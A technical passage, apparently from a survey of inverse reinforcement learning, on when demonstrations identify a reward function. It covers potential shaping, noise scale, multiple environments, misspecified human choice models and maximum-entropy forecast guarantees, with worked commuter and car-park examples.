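| Failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' results, the version without labels classified best but was further from the true reward than the standard fit, although they write that it came closest. It was probably further away because some tuned responses are more toxic than the originals, and putting extra weight on failures pushes the fit towards ranking those pairs the wrong way round. Patel and colleagues prove that their constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but this doesn't help if the constraints exclude the true reward.

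They also used the recovered rewards to tune a 360-million-parameter model afresh. After tuning, about 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true reward.

Their theory assumes a reward that is linear in frozen embeddings (fixed lists of numbers representing each text), which makes the standard fitting objective concave. The experiments used a two-layer network on top of the embeddings, for which the objective is not concave. Even with a linear reward, the set of failures changes during fitting, so the algorithm solves a sequence of different problems rather than a single convex programme.

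## Which rewards the data can single out

Behaviour in a single environment does not, in general, identify a reward. Economists say that data identify a quantity when only one value of it fits unlimited data. Even if an analyst has unlimited data and knows the expert's action probabilities π(a|s) exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, many rewards reach the same global maximum of the likelihood. She can't tell which of them the expert has, even when her solver finds that maximum.

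### A reward that always fits

One reward that fits any policy π giving every action a positive probability is r(s,a) = log π(a|s). Its soft value is zero in every state, so its softmax policy is π itself. Van der Laan and Kallus's method starts from this reward.

Under this reward, the expert appears to care about her actions and not about where they lead. On a deterministic map, the trajectory model doesn't assume such a short-sighted expert, because the backward pass makes each action's probability depend on everything that can follow. This differs from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which suggests that the model tacitly assumes one.

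Cao and colleagues also describe all the other rewards that fit. Choose any function v of the state and set

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a]

The soft Bellman equations now give Q = log π + v and V = v, so the policy is again π. Conversely, any reward that fits must satisfy log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s), which is the same formula with v = V. The family therefore contains every reward that fits, and any two of its members differ by potential shaping, a term of the form γE[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s). A reward table has |S||A| entries, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add to one. This leaves one free number per state, which matches the free choice of v(s).

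### Two rewards that disagree after roadworks

At a junction, a driver can take a northern road to a lakeside car park or a southern road to an ordinary car park. The discount factor is 0.9, and 71% of drivers go north. One explanation is that parking by the lake has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, which gives a northbound share of 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71. Another is that drivers like the northern road itself, with a reward of 0.9 for taking it, and don't care where they park. The second reward is the first plus shaping, with h = 1 at the lakeside car park and 0 elsewhere.

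Now roadworks swap the destinations, so the southern road leads to the lake. Only 29% of drivers will go north if they like the lake, but 71% still will if they like the northern road itself. The log-policy reward also predicts 71%.

This is consistent with a 1999 result of Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state that the person actually reaches. In the example, it would give a reward of 0.9 for arriving at the lakeside car park by either road, so it would predict that drivers still favour the lake after the roadworks. A reward table r(s,a) instead assigns the 0.9 to the northern road, because that road led to the lake when the analyst collected the data. Even a reward on arrival gives wrong predictions if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, drivers who like the lake go north 62% of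 the time, but the reward of 0.9 still predicts 71%.

### What linear features rule out

A linear reward θ·f limits the analyst to the members of the family that her features can express. Two weight vectors fit the data equally well exactly when their difference δ makes δ·f a shaping term. The data therefore identify the weights if no non-zero δ does this.

The curvature of the dual objective θ·F(E) − V(s₀) reveals such combinations. Let D(s,a) be the expected discounted total of δ·f after taking a in s and then following the model's policy. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations twice in the direction δ gives

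curvature of V(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ Var(D(sₜ,a))]

where the variance is over the policy's actions in state sₜ. It is zero only if D is the same for every action in every state the policy visits. D is then a function of the state alone, with δ·f(s,a) = D(s) − γE[D(s′)|s,a], which is a shaping term with h = −D. So on the states that people visit, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is singular exactly when some combination of features is a shaping term.

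In the car park example, let the features be "northern road" and "lakeside parking". The Hessian is

−0.21 × [1, 0.9; 0.9, 0.81]

and its determinant is zero because 0.81 = 0.9². The data show only that θ_road + 0.9θ_lake = 0.9. A solver that starts at zero and follows the gradient stops at weights of about 0.50 and 0.45, which predict that 52% will go north after the roadworks. Nothing in the likelihood favours these weights over any others on the line.

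Dropping one feature makes the Hessian invertible and the remaining weight unique, but that weight can still be wrong. With "northern road" as the only feature, the analyst gets a weight of 0.9 and a perfect fit, even if every driver was heading for the lake.

### Scale and noise

The soft Bellman equations above fix the noise level in people's choices at λ = 1. For a general λ, action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/λ), and V is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ). Multiplying every reward and λ by the same positive number changes no probability, so the data determine only the ratio of reward to noise. Setting λ = 1 therefore only chooses the units in which reward is measured.

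For the three commuter routes, a weight of −0.27 per minute with λ = 1 fits exactly as well as −2.7 per minute with λ = 10, and the trade-off is 4.8 minutes per toll in both cases. If a second group's fitted weights are twice as large, those drivers may care twice as much about time and tolls or choose half as noisily. If each toll costs £3, the analyst can express both the value of a minute (62p) and the noise level (£2.31) in money. But comparing how much two people care still requires assuming that a pound matters equally to both.

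Cao and colleagues treat λ as known. They note that Amin and Singh, in earlier work on experts who always choose optimally, could not recover the reward's scale even from several well-chosen environments.

### Knowing one reward in every state

The free number in each state is its value, so anything that determines V determines the whole reward. Suppose the analyst knows the reward r_J of one action J in every state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the equations for that action as a linear system. In the notation used here, its solution is

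V = (I − γP_J)⁻¹(r_J − log π_J)

where P_J is the transition matrix under J. The formula for the family then gives every other reward. GenPQR's requirement, a known average reward in each state under a reference policy, is a more general version of the same condition.

Economists often set some reward to zero to make up for what the data cannot determine. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examine what this does in models of firms that enter and leave a market. Suppose a firm pays 5 to enter, pays a fixed cost of 1 in each period it stays, and receives a scrap value of 2 when it leaves, with γ equal to 0.9. The analyst knows the firm's revenue and knows that staying out pays nothing, but she must still assume one more number. The last two columns give the discounted reward from entering and leaving one period later, before and after a subsidy that pays half the entry cost.

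| | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value | No subsidy | Half subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 1 | 2 | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 14 | 0 | 12 | −3.2 | 3.8 |

All three rows imply the same behaviour without the subsidy. With the subsidy, the third row predicts that firms will enter just to collect the scrap value, while the second understates the response. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulations, where setting the scrap value to zero could reverse the predicted effect.

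Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested such a restriction on real data. An earlier model of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They treated the resale price of land as a measure of V, which let them test the assumption that those costs were zero, and they rejected it.

### Two environments

If two groups share a reward but face different environments, the analyst can combine the constraints from both. Suppose she observes drivers before and after the roadworks. The first group gives θ_road + 0.9θ_lake = 0.9 and the second gives θ_road − 0.9θ_lake = −0.9, so the road is worth 0 and the lake 1. A second group with a different discount factor also works. At γ = 0.5, drivers give θ_road + 0.5θ_lake = 0.5, which yields the same answer when combined with the first equation.

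In general, an error in the reward goes undetected only if it is a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the only such terms are constants, and prove that the data then identify the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a computable check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The check places the matrices I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all actions. The condition holds exactly when the stacked matrix, which has 2|S| columns, has rank 2|S| − 1. In their experiments, it held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 cells when the experts differed only in how often their moves went astray,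 or only in their discount factors.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that a nearly singular linear system magnifies errors in the estimated policies. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the weight on the lake is the difference in log-odds between the two groups divided by 0.4. With 0.9 and 0.85, the divisor is 0.05. If each group has about 2,000 drivers, the weight's standard error is about 0.17 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

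The analyst must also know both discount factors. If she wrongly takes them to be 0.9 and 0.7, she infers a weight of 2 on the lake and −0.9 on the road, and this reward fits both groups perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had some reward that fitted. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. The two groups must also have the same noise level, or the analyst must know how the levels differ.

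Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from behavior, no matter how many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on an exogenous variable, which, like rain, evolves regardless of the person's actions and of the other variables. A driver's dislike of rain lowers her return by the same amount whichever road she takes, so her route choices can reveal only whether rain makes one road worse than another, not how much she dislikes rain itself.

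An assumption about the form of the reward can replace the second environment. If reward depends only on the state, drivers can't like the northern road for itself, so the lake must explain their choices. Cao and colleagues show that the data then identify the reward up to a constant if only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action. AIRL relies on a similar condition to separate reward from shaping. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether two discount factors are enough in one environment.

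### One environment with a deadline

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need only one environment, but they assume that its transitions are deterministic, that the task lasts a fixed number of steps, and that the reward for a step does not depend on when the person takes it. For two paths from the same start, the log-ratio of their probabilities is then the difference in their total rewards, which gives one linear equation in the rewards of single steps. These equations can be solved only if the available paths differ enough.

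To determine which rewards the data can single out, Kim and colleagues use a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. On a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square, the data can't single out one reward. Adding c to the reward on black squares and subtracting c/γ on white ones doesn't change behaviour, because every path alternates between the colours, so the total discounted reward changes by the same amount for all paths of the same length from the same start.

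The problem arises because every loop on the board has an even length. Cao and colleagues extend the result by proving that some deadline is long enough if the person can get from any state to any other and the loop lengths have no common divisor above 1. They assume the analyst knows the reward for ending in each state. If the person can stay put on her first square, 31 steps are enough on a 16×16 grid, because the farthest corner is at most 30 moves away.

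This method can fail when transitions are random. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the person does, so an extra reward of 10 in one state does not change her behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that the result still holds for random transitions when the actions in each state give as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states.

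### Predictions that survive

An analyst may not need to identify the reward to make a prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues sort hypothetical changes by whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same predicted behaviour. The formula for this family of rewards explains most of their results.

Adding a known amount to some rewards is safe, because rewards that differed by shaping before the change still do afterwards. For example, a toll that lowers the northern road's reward by 0.5 reduces its share to 60%, whether drivers like the road or the lake. Removing an action is safe for the same reason. Changing the transitions is generally not safe, because the shaping term contains the old transitions. A proportional change, such as the entry subsidy, is also generally not safe, because it rescales the shaping in one action but not in the others. In the farmland study, the restricted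 and unrestricted models agreed on how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a change resembling a fertiliser tax.

Predicting welfare, which economists often care about most, requires predicting behaviour correctly, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this isn't sufficient. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences and concluded that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Such a conclusion depends on both the recorded choices and the restrictions that select one set of preferences.

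Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from experts in two environments transfers to a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid with wind as an exogenous variable. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts in different winds, more experts did not narrow the set, and any reward consistent with the observed experts gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions.

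Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, and two experts gave a rank of only 552. The rewards that fitted still predicted behaviour correctly in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they restricted the reward to three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), two experts were enough to recover the weights exactly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues similarly find that most published predictions about changes in volatility are sound if the assumed form of the reward is correct, but would not be sound without that assumption.

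### One reward or the whole set

When a prediction depends on the choice of reward, the analyst can report its range. Suppose she assumes that drivers dislike neither the northern road nor the lake. The weights that fit then lie on the segment from (0.9, 0) to (0, 1), and the predicted share going north after the roadworks is between 29% and 71%. The midpoint of the segment predicts 50%, but reporting only that figure would hide how little the data narrow the prediction. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops this approach for economic models, including the statistical error in the ends of the range.

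Most IRL methods return a single reward, which is convenient for training a policy. They may choose it using a penalty, a large margin, a prior or the solver's starting point. The 2025 work on reward centroids instead averages over the feasible set, the rewards consistent with the data, so the reward it returns at least has a stated meaning as the average of that set.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set and drop the model of noise. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a bound εₖ on how far that person's return falls short of optimal. Rewards are non-negative and add up to one over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. A reward r is feasible if some value function v satisfies

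- v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)|s,a] for every state and action
- (1−γ) × (average v at the start) − Σ dₖ(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

where dₖ is demonstrator k's occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it adds up to one. These constraints are linear in r and v, so this returns to linear programming, but with room for imperfect people.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible rewards. Suppose one commuter always takes the toll road and is at most 0.1 from optimal. A reward of 1 for the toll road and 0 for the other two routes is then feasible. A second commuter with the same bound who always takes the main road rules that reward out. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the corresponding mixture of their bounds is small, every reward left in the set makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal.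 Poor demonstrators can also be enough if they are varied and their declared bounds are nearly exact. If a demonstrator falls short by about 0.3 and her declared bound is 0.3, the bound excludes rewards under which she would fall short by more.

Kim and colleagues also construct data sets on which a maximum entropy estimator, given each person's noise level, keeps a fixed error while their own bound becomes arbitrarily small. These are worst cases built for the proof, so they don't show how often the estimator fails in practice. The new method relies on the declared bounds, so if the analyst overrates a demonstrator, the set of rewards may exclude the true one. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every constraint, however many demonstrators she adds, so if she needs one informative reward, she still has to choose it by some other rule.

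## When people do not choose as the model says

An analyst singles out one reward by assuming a rule that turns rewards into choices. If people follow a different rule, the fitted weights can be wrong even when the log-likelihood is concave and has a single maximum.

### Only averages enter the fit

Three cycle paths with 0, 1 and 2 hills join two villages. Anna always takes the path with one hill. Ben alternates between the flat path and the path with two hills. Both average one hill per trip, so with hills as the only feature they have the same average log-likelihood:

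θ − log(1 + e^θ + e^2θ)

This is largest at θ = 0, so the fitted model gives each path a probability of one third, as if both cyclists were indifferent to hills. But Anna never uses two of the paths, and Ben never uses the third.

The average is a sufficient statistic, which means that if the model is correct, the rest of the record contains no further information about θ. Here the model is wrong, and the evidence against it is in the part of the record that the fit does not use. The analyst can find this evidence by comparing each path's predicted share with its recorded share.

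Adding the square of the number of hills as a second feature distinguishes the cyclists, since it averages 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben. However, both pairs of averages are on the boundary of what the paths can produce, so the weights grow without limit unless the analyst penalises them. Under the model, Ben still picks one of his two paths at random each day. The model could predict that he alternates only if the state included yesterday's path.

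### A missing feature

If the analyst of the three commuter routes has no toll data and fits only a weight on minutes, the weight that reproduces the average of 13 minutes is −0.109, compared with −0.268 when tolls are included.

| Route | Actual share | Fitted on minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 40% | 50% |
| Main road | 50% | 33% |
| Back road | 10% | 17% |

If the fastest road has a toll and the reward model leaves the toll out, drivers who avoid that road will seem not to mind a longer trip. If the toll were on the slowest road instead, leaving it out would exaggerate their dislike of long trips.

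The problem is concave and has a unique solution. With 100 drivers, the usual standard error is about 0.03. The weight from the full model is more than five standard errors away, because the standard error measures only sampling noise, not the effect of a missing feature. The warning sign is again the mismatch in the shares.

The error also affects predictions. If roadworks cut the travel time on the main road by two minutes, the full model predicts that the road's share will rise from 50% to 63%, while the model without tolls predicts a rise from 33% to 38%.

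### Routes that are nearly the same

In a log-linear model, the ratio of two routes' probabilities is exp(θ·f₁ − θ·f₂), whatever other routes exist. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is reasonable when the options are really distinct but fails when some are near-copies of each other.

Suppose the city builds a small roundabout on the main road, and the analyst lists the two ways round it as separate 14-minute routes. With the original weights, the main road is now counted twice, so its predicted share rises from 50% to 67%, and the toll road's falls from 40% to 27%. The model would predict the same shift if the main road had become 2.6 minutes faster.

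In Rust's account of the model, this happens because each option has its own independent shock. The two ways round share almost everything the analyst can't see, so a driver's shocks for them should be nearly equal. The model draws them separately, and the higher of two draws is, on average, higher than a single draw.

Refitting moves the error into the weights, as in the earlier example of the back road with two ways round a park. If the traffic stays at 40/50/10, the weights that reproduce it are −0.153 per minute and −0.141 per toll. These weights make a toll as bad as 0.9 minutes instead of 4.8, although the drivers haven't changed. The trajectory model has this fault because it gives every path its own share, which is also how it avoids label bias.

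*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose as the log-linear model predicts. Online participants saw drawings of paths around an obstacle. One group chose between a path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. From the first group's choices, the log-linear model predicts that 23% of the second group would choose the left path, but 41% did.

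The second group had only 37 people, so its 41% has a standard error of about 8 points. The estimate is precise enough to reject the prediction of 23%, but not to distinguish 41% from 47.5%. The participants also chose from a handful of drawings, which is much simpler than planning a route through a city.

### Repairs and whether they keep convexity

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which divides the exponentiated reward of each path by the density of paths with similar features:

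P(path i) ∝ exp(θ·fᵢ)/Dᵢ

If only identical features count as similar, each way round the roundabout has D = 2 and the model gives the original shares again. In continuous spaces, Dᵢ is a smooth measure of how many other paths have features near fᵢ. It doesn't depend on θ, so it acts like Dudík and colleagues' default distribution and the log-likelihood stays concave. But Dᵢ depends on all the other paths and isn't a product over the path's steps, so the backward pass no longer computes Z.

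One way transport researchers handle overlapping routes is to add a path-size term, β log PSᵢ, to each route's reward. PSᵢ is the average of 1/n over the route's length, where n is the number of listed routes that use each stretch. A route that overlaps with no other has PS = 1. If the two ways round the roundabout share 90% of their length, each has PS = 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 = 0.55. The problem stays concave because log PSᵢ is a known feature with weight β. However, the analyst needs a list of routes to calculate the term, and it is not a sum over road segments.

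Recursive logit needs no list of candidate routes, because it models the driver as choosing one road segment at a time, taking into account the soft value of what follows. On a deterministic map it is equivalent to the trajectory model, so on its own it also treats overlapping routes as unrelated alternatives. Analysts can add a link-size feature to each segment, equal to the traffic that the model predicts there under some fixed reference weights. The fitted model can then penalise segments that many routes share. Because the feature adds up over segments, the log-likelihood stays concave and the backward pass still works.

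Nested recursive logit changes the noise instead. Each junction s has its own scale λ(s), and

V(s) = λ(s) log Σ exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/λ(s))

A small scale at the roundabout means that drivers see little difference between the two ways round beyond what the analyst sees. The log-probability of a route is the sum of (r + V(s′) − V(s))/λ(s) over its steps. The value of each junction after the start therefore enters the sum twice. It is added after being divided by the previous junction's scale, and subtracted after being divided by its own. Since V is convex in θ, the log-likelihood is concave if the scales are known and never increase along a recorded route. It may not be concave if the scales increase somewhere along a route, or if the analyst estimates them together with θ.

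The table gives the toll road's predicted share after the roundabout opens, using the original weights. Without the roundabout, it is 40%.

| Model | Toll road | Concave in θ | Backward pass works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model or recursive logit | 27% | yes | yes |
| LESS, identical features only | 40% | yes | no |
| Path size with β = 1 | 38% | yes | no |
| Nested, scale 0.1 at the roundabout | 39% | if scales are fixed and never increase along a route | yes |

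A better model of choice should also give better estimates of rewards, but only if people follow it. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the log-linear model. In each case, the model that generated the data assigned more probability to the true reward.

In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration and up to 100 sampled paths, LESS gave more consistent results than the log-linear model on a task that involved keeping the mug away from a laptop. With all twelve demonstrations pooled, the log-linear model was more consistent when the samples were smallest. The experiment could not measure accuracy because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

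### Mistakes with a pattern

The log-linear model allows for mistakes but assumes that worse ones are rarer. People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the commuters wrongly believe that the main road takes 12 minutes instead of 14, and otherwise choose exactly as the model assumes. The 40/50/10 split then comes from weights of −0.201 per minute and −0.626 per toll, so a toll is as bad to them as 3.1 extra minutes. An analyst who uses the correct travel times infers that a toll is as bad as 4.8 extra minutes. Her model reproduces the shares exactly, so more data of the same kind will not reveal the error.

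An obvious response is to infer people's mistakes along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For every policy and every reward, some planner connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A commuter who takes the back road every day could be

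- a competent planner who likes the back road
- a planner who always does the opposite of what is best, and who hates the back road
- a creature of habit with no preferences about roads at all.

Observing her in more environments doesn't show which explanation is correct, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does next. By contrast, a second environment can often remove the ambiguity that arises when the model is correct. In the log-linear model, reversing the signs of both the reward and the noise level λ leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts exclude the reversed solution by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they like.

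When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program can produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three explanations of the commuter need little beyond the policy, so their programs are close to the minimum length. Reversing both a planner and its reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't even determine whether a reward has the right sign.

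These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible account of human biases is much longer than the minimum, but this is a conjecture. They support it with examples such as anchoring, in which people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number offer prices influenced by those digits. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each product, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

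They conclude that analysts need what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that can't be learned from observation. The log-linear model makes a very strong one, since it specifies the whole planner. They hope that weaker assumptions combined with enough data will suffice.

### How much error the models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when the analyst assumes one planner and the person uses another. They assume unlimited data and check whether the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter test is whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

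A model that assumes optimal behaviour fails both tests under any departure from its assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir's action model passes the weaker test whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The causal entropy model passes that test for a narrower range of behaviour. Both of these models pass the stricter test only if the noise level is the only thing they get wrong.

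The causal model tolerates noisy choices less well than the action model does, as the earlier label bias example shows, in which paths 1 and 2 share their first road. Suppose path 1 is the best, and the driver makes the right choice 51% of the time at each junction. She then takes path 1 on 26% of trips, path 2 on 25% and path 3 on 49%. The action model correctly infers that path 1 is the best, but the causal model infers that path 3 is, because it ranks whole paths by their probability. The causal model's fitting problem is convex, however, while the action model's likelihood can have several peaks.

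None of the standard models passes either test if the analyst uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. The paper proves that, however small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards holds for all rewards. It describes rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, although the formula gives an angle of 60 degrees. These results are less reassuring than Skalse and Abate's 2022 presumption that small errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities would lead to similar policies.

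The car park example shows how this can happen. With a true discount factor of 0.9, drivers who care only about the lake go north with log-odds of 0.9. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 accepts any weights with

θ_road + 0.89θ_lake = 0.9

One solution is a reward of 89.9 for the northern road and −100 for the lake. Under the true discount factor, going north is then worth 89.9 − 90 = −0.1, so this reward ranks the two roads in the wrong order.

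Such a reward needs two very large terms that almost cancel. If the analyst includes only the lake as a feature, she gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the set. Similarly, a small error in the transition probabilities matters more when large rewards almost cancel. For example, a gamble that pays 1,000 or −1,000 is worth 0 on average if the chance of winning is 50%, but 20 if it is 51%.

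Skalse and Abate also prove that for any planner that varies continuously with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 predict almost the same behaviour but represent opposite preferences. Someone this close to indifferent loses little if a machine acts on the wrong sign in the same environment, but the distance ignores scale and so counts this as the largest possible error.

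Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Their conclusion is more hopeful, however, because they identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They report that tests with simulated and human data support the theory.

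According to Skalse and Abate, many of these results assume strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c in every direction. A mistake in the model that shifts the gradient by ε then moves the maximum by at most ε/c. This bound is useful for the three routes, where an error of one percentage point in the recorded share of drivers paying tolls moves the fitted weight on tolls by about 0.125, or 10%. In the car park example with both features, the log-likelihood is concave but has zero curvature in one direction, so the bound fails.

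Skalse and Abate make three objections to Hong and colleagues' work: it doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds, it assumes a unique best-fitting reward, and it measures error by the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards give opposite rankings. An analyst who has fixed her features and their units can calculate the curvature for her own data. This answers the first two objections in her case, but not the third.

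In simulations of three environments, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that, for some kinds and amounts of irrationality, a robot that knew how a person chose learned more about the reward from an irrational person than from a rational one. Suppose someone can visit either a café, worth 1 or 3 to her, or a restaurant further on, worth 5. If she is far-sighted, she walks past the café in both cases. If she is short-sighted and halves delayed rewards, she stops at the café only if it is worth 3, so her choice reveals its value. The paper also found that the robot inferred the reward less accurately when it wrongly treated an irrational person as noisily rational.

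### A guarantee about prediction

The worst-case guarantee for maximum entropy forecasts, which Gleave and Toyer mention, holds even if people don't choose in a log-linear way. Let p be the log-linear distribution with the right averages, and q the unknown distribution of people's actual choices. A forecaster who uses p has an expected loss of

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = log Z(θ) − θ·Σ qᵢ fᵢ = log Z(θ) − θ·F(E)

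This is the same for every q with those averages. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss than p if people's choices follow p, so it has a higher worst-case loss than p.

For the two cyclists, the log-linear forecast gives each path one third and has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, for Anna and for Ben. A forecast that gives 98% to the path with one hill and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 0.02 for Anna but 4.6 for Ben. If a forecaster knows only that the cyclist averages one hill, equal thirds give the smallest worst-case loss.

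The commuters' missing toll data fits the same pattern. The model with minutes alone has an expected loss of 1.01 for any mixture of the three routes that averages 13 minutes, including the actual one. Recording tolls lowers the expected loss to 0.94. An extra feature can never raise the worst-case loss, because it can only rule out distributions that the forecaster would otherwise have to guard against.

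However, the guarantee requires a complete list of the possible paths and the true averages, which a sample gives only approximately. It also applies to forecasts, not rewards. The weight of zero is the safest basis for predicting which path Anna or Ben will take, but it would be a poor guide for building a new path for either of them.

The guarantee also does not cover a change in the environment. If the city abolishes the toll, the original fitted weights predict that 71% of commuters will use the former toll road. But if the commuters wrongly believe that the main road takes 12 minutes, only 55% will. Both accounts exactly fit the shares recorded before the change.
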